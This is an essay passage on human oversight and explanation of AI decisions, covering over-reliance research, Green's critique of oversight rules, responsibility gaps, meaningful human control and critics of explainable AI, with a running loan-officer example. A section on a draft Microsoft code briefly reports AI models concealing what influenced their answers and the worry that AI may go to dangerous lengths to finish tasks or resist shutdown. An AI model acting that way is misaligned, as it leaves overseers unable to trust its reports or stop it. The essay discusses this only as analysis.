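Checking advice takes effort, and people may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues studied this by asking 731 people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn by being right. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a difficult maze much easier to check. A line drawn through a maze is ideal for this because anyone can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall.

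Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued the same year that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Most explanations of AI outputs don't let people do this. A loan officer who learns that an applicant's debts lowered the applicant's score by 12 points still can't tell whether 12 is too many. If the officer learns instead that the model relied on a missed payment in March, she can check the file to see whether the payment belongs to someone else with the same name.

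*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used an AI's explanations more often when deciding also said they were more willing to rely on it, while people who used the underlying evidence said they were less willing. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to look at the evidence. Still, a lender that wants its officers to check scores would do better to give them the documents than a well-written summary.

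Earlier research summarised in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that people who know little about a task are more likely to over-rely on AI, because they are less able to judge whether its answers are correct. Expertise should therefore also make checking easier, but it may not always improve people's decisions. In Dell'Acqua's study, the more experienced recruiters appeared to do better than the less experienced ones with the weakest AI aid, but worse with the one that was almost always right. The experienced recruiters were readier to trust their own judgement, which helps only when the advice needs correcting.

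People may also need to find out afterwards whether they were right. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined these studies and found that only 10 gave participants the correct answers during the task. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

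When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though that estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no benefit. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Still, it makes sense that people need feedback to learn which explanations to distrust.

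Loan officers get very little of this feedback. An officer who approves a loan against the model's advice may learn years later whether the borrower repaid, but if she refuses a loan, she will never know whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argued in 2022 that results like these undermine a common way of regulating AI. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

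1. Policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if the overseer can notice the algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
3. Research shows that people usually can't do this reliably.
4. So these policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without giving the public the protection that was supposed to justify using them.

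Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a tool that wrongly flags one claimant in ten for fraud. Nobody would let the tool cut off benefits by itself, so the agency promises that an official will review every flagged case, and the tool goes into use. If the official confirms nearly all of the flags, the claimants are hardly better off than if the tool had decided alone, and the agency can blame the official for the mistakes.

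The third step is the most open to doubt. Bansal and colleagues found that people and AI together could do better than either alone. Much of the evidence also comes from people recruited online who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task, and a fraud investigator with years of experience might do much better. However, the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were professionals who had practised with the aid, and those given the 85% accurate one still did worse than it would have done alone.

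One could also object to the second step, because overseers do more than correct predictions. A loan officer can listen to an applicant explain that she closed two credit cards to avoid debt, a reason the model cannot take into account. Even an officer who rarely improves on the model's accuracy may be worth having if applicants can talk to her. But then the lender should give her time to hear them, and should not describe her as a safeguard against the model's errors.

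Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get approval through a democratic process. Someone who thinks overseers are better than the experiments suggest can accept most of this, because the agency should be able to show it if that's true.

### Designing better oversight

One proposed remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. This seems to have helped in one of the experiments on apartment prices, where participants who made their own estimate first were better at correcting the model's mistakes. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people over-relied less on an AI when they had to decide first, wait for its advice or ask for it than when they received advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the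 designs that reduced over-reliance most.

Deciding first can also make people rely too little on advice. Everyone in the hotel review experiment answered before seeing the advice, and most people then stuck to their answers. Deciding first is therefore best suited to work where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

Another remedy is to show people reasons against the advice. Bansal and colleagues explained only the AI's preferred answer when the AI was confident, and explained the alternative as well when it was not. There were signs that this made people's agreement with the AI more appropriate, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low, on the reasoning that a sceptical person will examine an explanation critically, whereas a trusting one may accept anything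 plausible.

Training is promising because few experiments have let people learn. Berger and colleagues looked at three studies that recorded every decision and found that people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when the task gave them useful clues about when to do so. A lender could train its officers on old loans, showing them the application, the score and the explanation, and then whether the borrower repaid. The officers would get feedback in a week that normally takes years, but the training would leave out everyone the lender had refused.

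Designers can't rely on intuition to choose between these remedies. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that showing people separate advice based on each type of input made them less likely to overrule wrong advice than showing them a single combined recommendation, even though separate advice might seem more helpful.

### What an overseer needs

If a lender wants a loan officer to be a real check on its model, it must give her enough time to examine the evidence. An officer who must clear 100 files a day can do little more than confirm the scores. Extra time will not help much if she spends it reading the model's explanation. In the experiment with persuasive explanations, people spent much longer on the most persuasive kind without becoming noticeably more accurate.

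The officer also needs information that does not come from the model, such as the applicant's documents and a chance to speak to the applicant. The lender should tell the officer which kinds of application the model has got wrong before, flag unusual cases, and let her know how her past decisions turned out. An overall accuracy of 90% is very little help in deciding whether to trust a particular score.

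Finally, the officer needs the authority to act on her judgement. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard a score, but she is unlikely to do so if every disagreement needs a manager's signature or counts against her bonus. She should also be able to have the model suspended if she keeps seeing the same mistake.

The lender can test whether this is enough. It could mix old applications with scores it knows are wrong into her work, then record how often she overrules those scores and how often she overrules correct ones. If she misses most of the wrong scores, the lender should change her job or the model, and stop telling applicants that her review protects them.

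## Whether an explanation gives people control

Even a loan officer with enough time, evidence and authority will let some wrongful refusals through, and it may be hard to say who should answer for them. The officer relied on a score that nobody could explain to her. The managers relied on tests of the model, and the engineers never chose the rule that produced the score. Some writers on AI ethics hope explanations can solve this problem by giving people enough control over a system to be fairly held responsible for what it does.

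### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on its operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. The operator therefore accepts responsibility for the results if she uses the machine as instructed. If it behaves in some other way, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded.

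No manual can say exactly what a machine will do if it keeps learning while people use it. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The argument that nobody is responsible runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine did only if she had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it would do.
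2. A machine that changes its own rules during use will do some things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted or prevented.
3. So it is not fair to hold anyone responsible for those things.

Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. An expert cannot always check every output. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. It is intended for places without an experienced pathologist, and would be unnecessary if an expert were there to check its diagnoses.

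The argument overlooks that people can often predict a kind of mistake without predicting when it will happen. The lift's manufacturer could not have known that the executive would be stranded that day. But Matthias says that a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, so the manufacturer could have expected some long waits and set a limit on them. The lender is in a better position if its model stops learning before it goes into use, because the lender can then test the finished model on past applications. It can't tell which applicants the model will wrongly refuse, but it knows there will be some and can decide whether to let them appeal.

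The argument is more convincing when nobody had a reason to look for the harm. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a small child.

### Tracking and tracing

There would be no gap if people had the right kind of control over learning machines, usually called "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Campaigners and diplomats used it without agreeing on what it meant, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The paper starts from the point that a person's presence is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but does not control it in any way that matters morally.

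Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system that meets it would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did this very well, but only by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing.

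The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold those effects against her. She need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive.

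A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the lender's model gives low scores only to people who cannot afford the repayments, and would have scored them higher if they could. Its engineers know its limits but assume that the managers will answer for how the lender uses it. The managers accept that they will be blamed but do not know those limits. The model meets the tracking condition but fails the tracing condition, because no single person both understands the model and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it. The wolf program would meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition if a developer knew that it relied on snow and accepted responsibility for its mistakes.

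Meeting both conditions does not make a decision good. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it. A lender that deliberately used postcodes to exclude an ethnic minority could also have meaningful control over its decisions.

Neither condition mentions an explanation of a particular output. The developers of the wolf program could have found its fault by testing it on pictures of huskies in snow. An explanation that highlighted the snow would have shown them what to test, but they might have thought of it anyway. Tracing requires someone to understand the system's capabilities, and she might learn enough about them from thorough testing.

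### The argument that control needs explanation

Joshua Brand, a researcher at the engineering school Télécom Paris, nonetheless argues that explanations are necessary for meaningful human control. The argument can be set out like this:

1. People have meaningful control over a decision only if someone is responsible for it.
2. Someone is responsible for a decision only if she can justify it.
3. She can justify a decision that relies on an AI system only if she has an explanation of the system's output.
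4. So people have meaningful control over such a decision only if they have an explanation of the output.

The first premise is true of "meaningful control" in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, because their tracing condition is partly about responsibility. It is not true of control in the everyday sense. A child who got hold of the lender's password could approve every application, but nobody would hold her fully responsible. Making someone responsible does not give her control either. The lender could name a manager as responsible for every refusal without giving her any way to reverse one.

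The second premise is too strong, since people are often responsible for things they cannot justify, as the drunk driver is. If a lender were not responsible for refusals it could not justify, it would have a reason to buy the most opaque model it could find. More plausibly, a responsible person must be someone whom others can fairly ask for a justification. This is close to Coeckelbergh's view that responsibility includes answering to the people affected. A lender that cannot justify a refusal is still responsible for it, and has failed to meet that responsibility.

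Whether the third premise is true depends on what else the person knows. A doctor can justify following a program by pointing to trials in which it was right more often than doctors were. A loan officer who has examined an applicant's income and debts herself can justify a refusal without mentioning the program's score. But if she has only the score, she needs an explanation of it to tell the applicant whether their postcode counted against them.

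Liu and Xu connect explanation to control more directly. They argue that people can intervene effectively in a system's decisions only if they understand how the system makes them. This claim avoids the problem with Brand's second premise because it does not involve responsibility. But some interventions require much less understanding than others.

### Four cases

A person can understand an output without being able to change the outcome, or the other way round. The cases below test the argument on people who can do both, one or neither.

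| Person | Understands the output? | Can change the outcome? | Result for the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer who sees why a score is low and may overrule it | Yes | Yes | All three premises can hold |
| Refused applicant who knows exactly why but cannot appeal | Yes | No | She has an explanation but no control |
| Operator who can only switch the model off | No | Only by stopping it | The third premise fails |
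| Clerk who can only pass on refusals | No | No | The second premise fails for the managers |

Suppose the officer sees that the model marked an applicant down for closing two credit cards. She asks the applicant why he closed them, gets a good answer and approves the loan. The officer can justify her decision, is responsible for it, and needed the explanation to know what to ask about. Her control also depends on the lender carrying out her decision. Liu and Xu likewise argue that a doctor who disputes a program's diagnosis must be able to change it, and that the change must take effect.

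The refused applicant learns that her postcode lowered her score. She may understand the refusal as well as anyone at the lender, but without an appeal she can do nothing about it. This is consistent with Brand's argument that explanation is necessary for control but not sufficient. Her lack of an appeal is a good objection to a lender that offers her the explanation as if it gave her control. The lender's managers may have meaningful control, since they know the rule and can change it, but one such person satisfies the tracing condition, and that person need not be the applicant. If the explanation had been about her debts, she could have paid them off, which might give her some influence over her next application.

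The operator notices that the model has refused twice as many people this morning as it did yesterday, and switches it off. She can justify this by the number of refusals alone, so she has some control without an explanation, contrary to Brand's third premise and to Liu and Xu's claim about intervention. But her control is crude. She cannot tell whether the model is at fault or whether more people with large debts happened to apply, and she would not notice a mistake that affected only a few applicants. She also cannot give a loan to anyone the model has wrongly refused.

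In some settings an operator can override a system intelligently without an explanation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the systems that steer aircraft away from each other. In an emergency, pilots have only a split second and normally defer to the system, but they may overrule it in certain circumstances, such as when the other pilot is obviously overriding their own system. Pilots need to have learned beforehand when to do this, and an explanation of the system's advice would probably come too late to help.

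The clerk who reads a refusal off a screen has no control over it and is not responsible for it. Suppose nobody else at the lender can explain or reverse it either, because the managers bought an opaque model and made no provision for mistakes. Then nobody has meaningful control over the refusal. But the managers are responsible for it because they chose the arrangement, much as the drunk driver is responsible for her crash. Brand's second premise fails here because the managers are responsible for a refusal they cannot justify.

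### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the AI models it develops itself. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) summarises the code's rules on human control. Models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. When they work on their own, they must stop at an agreed point unless someone authorises them to continue. They must also fail at a task rather than violate the code in a meaningful way. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) presents such rules as a response to the concern that AI may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

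The rule about shutdown requires control that doesn't depend on explanation. A person can stop a model without knowing why it acted as it did, which is useful because she may have to act before anyone can find out. Microsoft can also test whether its models follow the rule by trying to shut them down in many situations, though a model might behave differently in one nobody has tried.

The rule about failing a task doesn't require an explanation either. Unlike a stop button, it doesn't need anyone to step in, so it protects people only if the model detects that it is about to break the code. In this respect, it is closer to the tracking condition.

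Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the draft code still requires models to make their reasoning visible and not to conceal their actions. Someone who can stop a model needs to know when to do so, and visible reasoning could help if it is faithful. But in Anthropic's 2025 experiments with hints, the models often didn't mention what had influenced their answers.

It is too early to say how much control the code will provide. Microsoft was not using the draft to train its models at the time of publication, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code ranks above the policies of operators, the organisations that build products with the models, and those policies rank above users' preferences. If a lender used one of these models to assess loan applications, the lender would be the operator and its loan officers would be the users.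 The applicant would have no place in this ranking, so the code would give her no control over the decision.

### How explanations can shift blame

An explanation can make people appear to have more control than they do. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations can therefore draw blame away from developers, and that some of it may fall on the software. They borrow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that we blame people in response to the reasons they acted on. On this view, a program that seems to give its reasons may also seem to deserve blame.

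People may also blame the person the decision is about. If the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt, others may conclude that the refusal was her own fault. But she did not choose the cut-off or how heavily debt counts, and the lender may have picked this explanation from many true ones. Lima and colleagues worry that developers could deliberately give such explanations to escape responsibility.

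This argument is conceptual, and Lima and colleagues did not test it in an experiment. They cite research in which people blamed an algorithm that made bail decisions about as much as a human judge. That suggests people are willing to blame software, but not that an explanation makes them more willing.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a similar danger for people who operate automated systems, who can be blamed when a system fails even though they had little control over it. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a misleading light in the control room had suggested that a stuck-open valve was closed.

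A loan officer could end up in the same position. Suppose she has little time for each file, and the lender displays an explanation beside each score and records that she confirmed the score. When a wrongful refusal is discovered, the lender can say that she saw the reasons. Without the explanation, she could have said that she had no way of knowing. But in experiments, explanations have rarely made people much better at catching a system's mistakes, so the lender would be blaming her for missing a mistake that most people would have missed.

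### Duties for designers and deployers

Lima and colleagues still consider explanations necessary for using these systems responsibly. They recommend models that people can interpret from the start, and binding regulation that stops designers from escaping responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise think designers must make it reasonably easy for operators to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. If an operator could not do her job because the designers neglected this, the designers may be responsible.

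Duties like these also narrow Matthias's gap, because they concern things that people can foresee and influence. The lender can test the model on different groups of applicants, give its officers enough time, and set up a way to reverse mistakes. If it does none of this, it is to blame for the neglect, even though nobody could have predicted each wrongful refusal.

Sometimes a system will cause harm even though everyone has done their duty. Matthias compares such cases to the loss of a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, where nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. But legislators can make a company pay for harm without blaming it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only that someone caused the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge and intention. Lima and colleagues report that some manufacturers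 of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for any accidents their cars cause. It seems fair to expect something similar of a lender, since it profits from the model.

Compensation would still not give the applicant control over the decision. For that, she needs to be able to appeal to someone who can change it.

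## The objection that the demand assumes human control over machines

An appeal helps a refused applicant only if the person hearing it can judge the refusal. Some critics of explainable AI doubt that people can judge what learned systems do, at least in the way codes of ethics expect. They suspect that anyone who demands explanations takes for granted a control over machines that people do not have. No single critic makes the whole argument, but one can assemble it from their writings:

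1. Anyone who asks a machine to account for itself to human judgement makes that judgement the final standard.
2. This makes sense only if people can put the machine's operations in human terms and act on what they learn.
3. Learned systems use abstractions that need not match human ones, so people cannot do this.
4. So the demand for explanation assumes a human control that is missing.

An abstraction here is a way of grouping things and ignoring their differences. A loan officer might group some applicants as "people with unstable jobs". The lender's model also groups applicants, but its groups may not match any phrase the officer could use.

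### What "assumes" could mean

The applicant who asks why she scored 20 might be assuming that humans control the machine, that they should, or that human control is part of what accountability means.

| Sense | What she is committed to | What would count against her |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | People at the lender already understand and direct the model | Evidence that they do not |
| Goal | They should come to understand and direct it, or stop using it | Evidence that this is impossible or not worth the cost |
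| Part of accountability | Somebody must answer for the refusal, and others may judge the answer | A reason why no person or institution should have to answer |

A loan applicant can ask for an explanation without believing that the lender has one. The objection would show that she was naive only if she assumed that people do control the machine. A tax inspector who asks for a shop's accounts does not assume that the shopkeeper kept any, and if there are none, the inspector has learned something important. Accountability requires somebody who can answer, but that need not be the machine.

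The objection counts against a lender that cites its explanations as proof that its staff are in control. It would also count against the goal if nobody could ever understand such models, and one critic comes close to arguing this.

### Abstractions with no common measure

Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, starts with two programs that play the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from millions of moves by past players and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind described it as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge" and called its play superhuman. Fazi prefers "non-human", because the program played differently from humans, not just better.

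The same can be true of simpler tasks. To recognise a handwritten zero, a person might look for an upright oval. A neural network detects complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels, which it processes as tables of numbers. Fazi argues that a person would not and could not have picked out these patterns.

Fazi calls human and machine abstractions incommensurable. The term comes from Greek mathematics, where it describes two lengths with no common unit, such as the side and diagonal of a square. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied it to successive scientific theories. Fazi argues that an explanation requires the explainer and the listener to share some experience, and that people and machines share none. Engineers who open the black box may therefore find nothing to translate into human terms, because "the possibility of human representation never existed in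 the first place".

Fazi also weakens this conclusion by conceding that people can still partially compare their own abstractions with a machine's, and by describing the machine's as beyond human expression "at present". Kuhn thought that people could interpret a term that they could not translate. For example, chemists once held that burning wood gives off a substance called phlogiston. No modern word means the same, but a student can learn how those chemists used the word and follow their reasoning. If people can learn a machine's abstractions in this way, they don't need a translation.

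The network that reads handwriting also has more in common with people than the argument suggests, because people decided what counts as a zero and labelled the examples. They can therefore judge the network's answers even if they cannot follow its intermediate steps. People also defined what the lender's model predicts, which is whether a borrower will repay.

The diagonal of a square is incommensurable with its side, but anyone can calculate their ratio to as many decimal places as they need, and 1.414 is accurate enough for a carpenter. Similarly, the applicant needs a description of the model that is accurate enough for her purpose. Post-hoc methods often fail to provide one, but these failures concern particular methods and questions, and do not show that nobody could do better.

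### Nobody gives a full account

In *Cloud Ethics*, Amoore (2020) thinks that people and algorithms can both give only partial accounts of themselves, and that ethics should begin with "the opacity, partiality, and illegibility of all forms of giving an account". The philosopher Judith Butler had argued that a person's account of herself always leaves something out, because parts of her own story are unavailable to her. Whereas critics in the double-standard debate used human opacity to argue for asking less of machines, Amoore uses it to question whether anyone, human or not, could give the complete account that transparency is supposed to provide.

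It is also hard to say who would be giving the account. For *Doubtful Algorithms*, Amoore interviewed people who design neural networks for border control. One said that he "plays with" his networks. He takes an experimental model to the border staff in the next building, compares its risk scores with the results they want, and adjusts the model. A small adjustment can change whom the officers stop. The decision depends on designers, officers and the records of past travellers, but the officer at the desk sees only a single number between 0 and 1, with no sign of the doubts about where to set the thresholds. Amoore therefore calls the "human in the loop", who is supposed to guarantee that the decision is ethical, "an impossible figure".

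Amoore's example of a better practice comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had put the chance of a failed mission at 1 in 100,000. Feynman asked people who had worked on different parts of the shuttle to write their own estimates on slips of paper. The seal engineers wrote 1 in 25, and the estimate for the engines was 1 in 200. The night before the launch, engineers had warned NASA not to fly below 53°F, the coldest temperature of any earlier shuttle launch. Managers left temperature out of the decision because the evidence was incomplete, and launched at 28°F. NASA's single figure did not reflect the doubts that the people closest to the machine still had.

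This example supports the demand for explanation more than Amoore allows. Feynman showed the commission that a piece of the rubber seal lost its resilience in iced water. That was an explanation in human terms that engineers could act on. Amoore holds that Feynman was dramatising how incalculable the risk was, not correcting NASA's figure. Yet two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, about 1 in 68, and some of the risk figures were much closer to that rate than others.

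In a forum on *Cloud Ethics* introduced by Dwyer and O'Grady, the geographer Emily Gilbert asks whether Amoore's approach avoids accountability for algorithms' effects. Amoore replies that partial accounts give people more places to intervene. For instance, when Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software, Amoore would have people ask which other forms of recognition might spread while the company appeared accountable. That question is useful to a campaigner, but less so to someone the police have wrongly identified, who needs to know which person or body must correct the mistake.

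### Relations other than mastery

Perhaps people should not want to control machines if control means giving orders to a servant. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon argued in 1958 that people tended to see machines either as slaves or as threats because they did not understand how machines worked. He admired what he called open machines, which leave room for adjustment and which users can repair, extend and change, whereas the user of a closed machine sees only its inputs and outputs.

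In *Openness and Closure*, Morato, Viana and Reigeluth (2025) ask whether explainable AI could make software more open in Simondon's sense. They imagine a credit-scoring system that tells an applicant which factors affected her score, where her data came from and how the system weighed it. She could test how a higher income would change her score. She might then negotiate with the bank, join a pressure group or a collective lawsuit, or ask whether banks should automate such decisions at all. In this relationship, people would organise and adjust machines without dominating them or submitting to them.

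Morato and colleagues also warn that simplified explanations can create a misleading sense of control. In one of their examples, ChatGPT explains how it counted the days between two dates by displaying code. This may dispel the illusion that it thinks like a person, but a user who cannot read code learns little else. They therefore want schools to teach how technical systems work. Simondon thought that a child should know what self-regulation is, just as she knows mathematical theorems.

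Although this view rejects mastery, it asks for more human influence than most codes of ethics do. Morato and colleagues argue that users should be able to change a system, not only understand it. So if the demand for explanation assumes too much human control, they would respond by giving people more control. But a loan applicant who could change the lender's model by herself might approve her own loan, so in lending it would make more sense to give this power to regulators or groups of borrowers.

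### Explanations that arise in use

*Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji, 2026) challenges the idea that an explanation is already inside a model and only has to be extracted. It draws on Karen Barad, whose philosophy grew out of quantum physics. When particles of light pass through two slits, they form a striped pattern on a screen, but the pattern disappears if experimenters measure which slit each particle goes through. Barad concludes that what people observe is inseparable from the equipment and the observer. Morreale and colleagues think the same of explanations, which they say emerge when a particular person uses a particular method on a model in a particular setting.

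Research that looks inside language models gives this objection some support. In one study, researchers grouped several of a model's internal features under the label "Michael Jordan". Morreale and colleagues point out that some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. So although the researchers had found something in the model, the neat label was partly their own contribution.

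The lender's SHAP explanations similarly depended on the observer, since the share assigned to the applicant's income changed when the lender compared her with somebody else. But once someone has chosen the question, the answer no longer depends on them. Anyone who reruns the model with the other postcode will get 45, whatever their background or purpose. People can therefore accept that explanations depend on who is asking and still call some of them false.

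Morreale and colleagues also cite Fazi's claim that human and machine abstractions have no common measure, but that claim fits badly with Barad's philosophy. Fazi relies on a deep separation between people and machines, whereas Barad denies that observer and observed are separate before they meet. If meaning emerges when people work with a model, there is no general reason to expect that people can't understand it.

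The ethical part of Morreale and colleagues' argument is compatible with the demand for explanation. They hold researchers responsible for deciding what an explanation leaves out and for noticing whom that decision excludes. Anyone who sets up an explanation makes this decision, so on this view a lender that chooses a comparison because it makes a refusal look reasonable would also be responsible.

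### Explaining without revealing the process

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) rejects the idea that people must put a machine's operations in human terms before it can explain anything. Esposito, a sociologist, follows Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which listeners form their own thoughts in response to what a speaker says rather than receiving the speaker's thoughts. When someone explains why he missed a meeting, he gives his colleagues a new statement that helps them make sense of what he did, without telling them anything about his neurons. The explanation succeeds if they understand enough to respond or object.

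On this view, a model can remain opaque while a separate program answers questions about its outputs. The answers may not match how the model produced the output, and they may vary between users. Esposito thinks this can still give people a form of control, because they can explore, check and contest what the machine has done.

This account sets too low a standard for a successful explanation. Suppose the lender's program gives the applicant's debts as the reason for refusing her, when the reason was her postcode. She understands the answer, objects to it and pays off a credit card, so the communication has worked by Esposito's standard. But she has objected to the wrong thing and still won't get a loan. An explanation gives her control only if it is also true of the model in the respects that matter to her, such as whether reducing her debts would change the decision.

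Esposito does not claim that successful explanations guarantee good results. Users may make sense of a machine's explanation and still use it badly, which Esposito treats as a separate problem.

### Which people have control

The phrase "human control" can hide large differences between people. *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy* (Stamboliev, 2023) discusses the Dutch tax authorities, which between 2013 and 2019 used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. The system penalised people who were not Dutch or had a second nationality. The authorities wrongly pursued thousands of people for money, driving many into poverty, and some lost custody of their children. The government resigned over the scandal.

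Many scholars concluded that officials should have had a system they could understand. Stamboliev agrees that this would be a good start, but objects that research on explainable AI tends to treat opacity as a technical fault for specialists to repair. That leaves out who has the power to introduce, explain or reject such a system. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff made a related point in 2020 about the word "artificial". Much commercial AI depends on human work, such as that of users who label pictures without thinking of it as work, so talk of autonomous machines can draw attention away from the companies that organise this work.

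This political criticism also counts against the claim that human control is missing. The parents had no control over the algorithm, and even the officials may not have understood it. But the authorities could have stopped using it on any day between 2013 and 2019, so people did control it, though badly.

An explanation could still have helped the parents if someone had been required to listen to their complaints. A parent who learned that her second nationality had raised her risk score would have had strong grounds to complain.

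### Answers to the objection, and replies

A patient who asks her doctor to explain a diagnosis wants to decide what happens to her body. She doesn't think she knows more medicine than the doctor, and her judgement is final about that decision but not about the disease. Asking a machine for an explanation makes human judgement final in the same limited way. A lender's model may predict defaults better than any person. But whether a lender should refuse people because of their postcodes is a question about how people should treat one another, and only human judgement seems able to settle it.

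The demand can also make sense when people don't yet understand the machine. Like the tax inspector, the applicant can ask for something the lender ought to have but may lack. She is asking the lender, not the model, so the lender can comply by switching to a model people can understand, or by having an officer decide on grounds the officer can state, even if nobody ever understands the present model.

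The applicant can often object without a complete translation. To object to the use of her postcode, she only needs to know whether it affected the model's output, which the lender can check by running the model twice and changing only the postcode.

Critics could reply that such answers defend the demand by limiting what AI may do. Esposito quotes David Weinberger's warning that requiring explanations could mean "forcing the AI to be artificially stupid". This would be a serious loss if people required explanations of everything, including moves in Go. But the demand mainly concerns decisions that seriously affect people, and it reduces accuracy only where an opaque model predicts better.

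Amoore could reply that institutions will present a partial account as if it were complete. This is a danger, because an applicant who is told about her postcode may think she has been told everything. The lender should also tell her what it cannot rule out, such as a hidden proxy for race.

Fazi could reply that people who look only for translations will overlook whatever is new in how machines work. That may be true of philosophers and scientists, but a loan applicant isn't trying to understand a new kind of thought and can reasonably leave that to them.

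### What the critics would put in place of explanation

Most of these critics would keep some form of explanation but add to it or change its purpose. The last column of the table shows how their proposals would apply to the refused applicant.

| Critic | Proposal | What it could give the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Fazi | A theory of knowledge for machines that does not start from human experience | Nothing directly |
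| Amoore | Partial accounts that bring back the doubts a single score hides | An admission of how uncertain her score is, and of who chose the cut-off |
| Morato and colleagues | Technical education, and systems that users can question and change | The knowledge to test her score and press for different rules |
| Morreale and colleagues | Interfaces that display several explanations, including conflicting ones | Her score compared with those of several different people |
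| Stamboliev | An AI literacy that deals with access and power as well as algorithms | A say in whether lenders may use such models |

Morreale and colleagues give the most concrete design, for a program that composes music from written requests. A developer who wants to know what the program has learned about "sacred" music could ask for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony, then replace "sacred" with "religious" or remove one region's recordings from the training data. Several people would comment on how the music changed. The comparison might reveal that organs and choirs appear only when the data includes music from a particular region. Morreale and colleagues have not tested the design with users. In lending, it would need a safeguard, because a lender that can show many explanations can also hide the damaging one among them.

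Amoore's proposal is harder to put into practice. Jeffery (2021), in *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, counts the book's avoidance of policy and concrete action among its greatest merits. Erin McElroy, who reviewed the book for *Society and Space*, is less satisfied and points to people who already organise against harmful systems. Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition in their building. They controlled the outcome because they could act together, without first needing an explanation of how the software matched faces. But this kind of control works best before a system is in use, and a tenant already locked out by one would still want to know why.

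### Teaching a machine's concepts to grandmasters

Experiments can partly test the claim that people cannot grasp what learned systems have learned. Lisa Schut and colleagues ran one in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), using AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. A system trained this way is among the most likely to have abstractions that do not come from human players.

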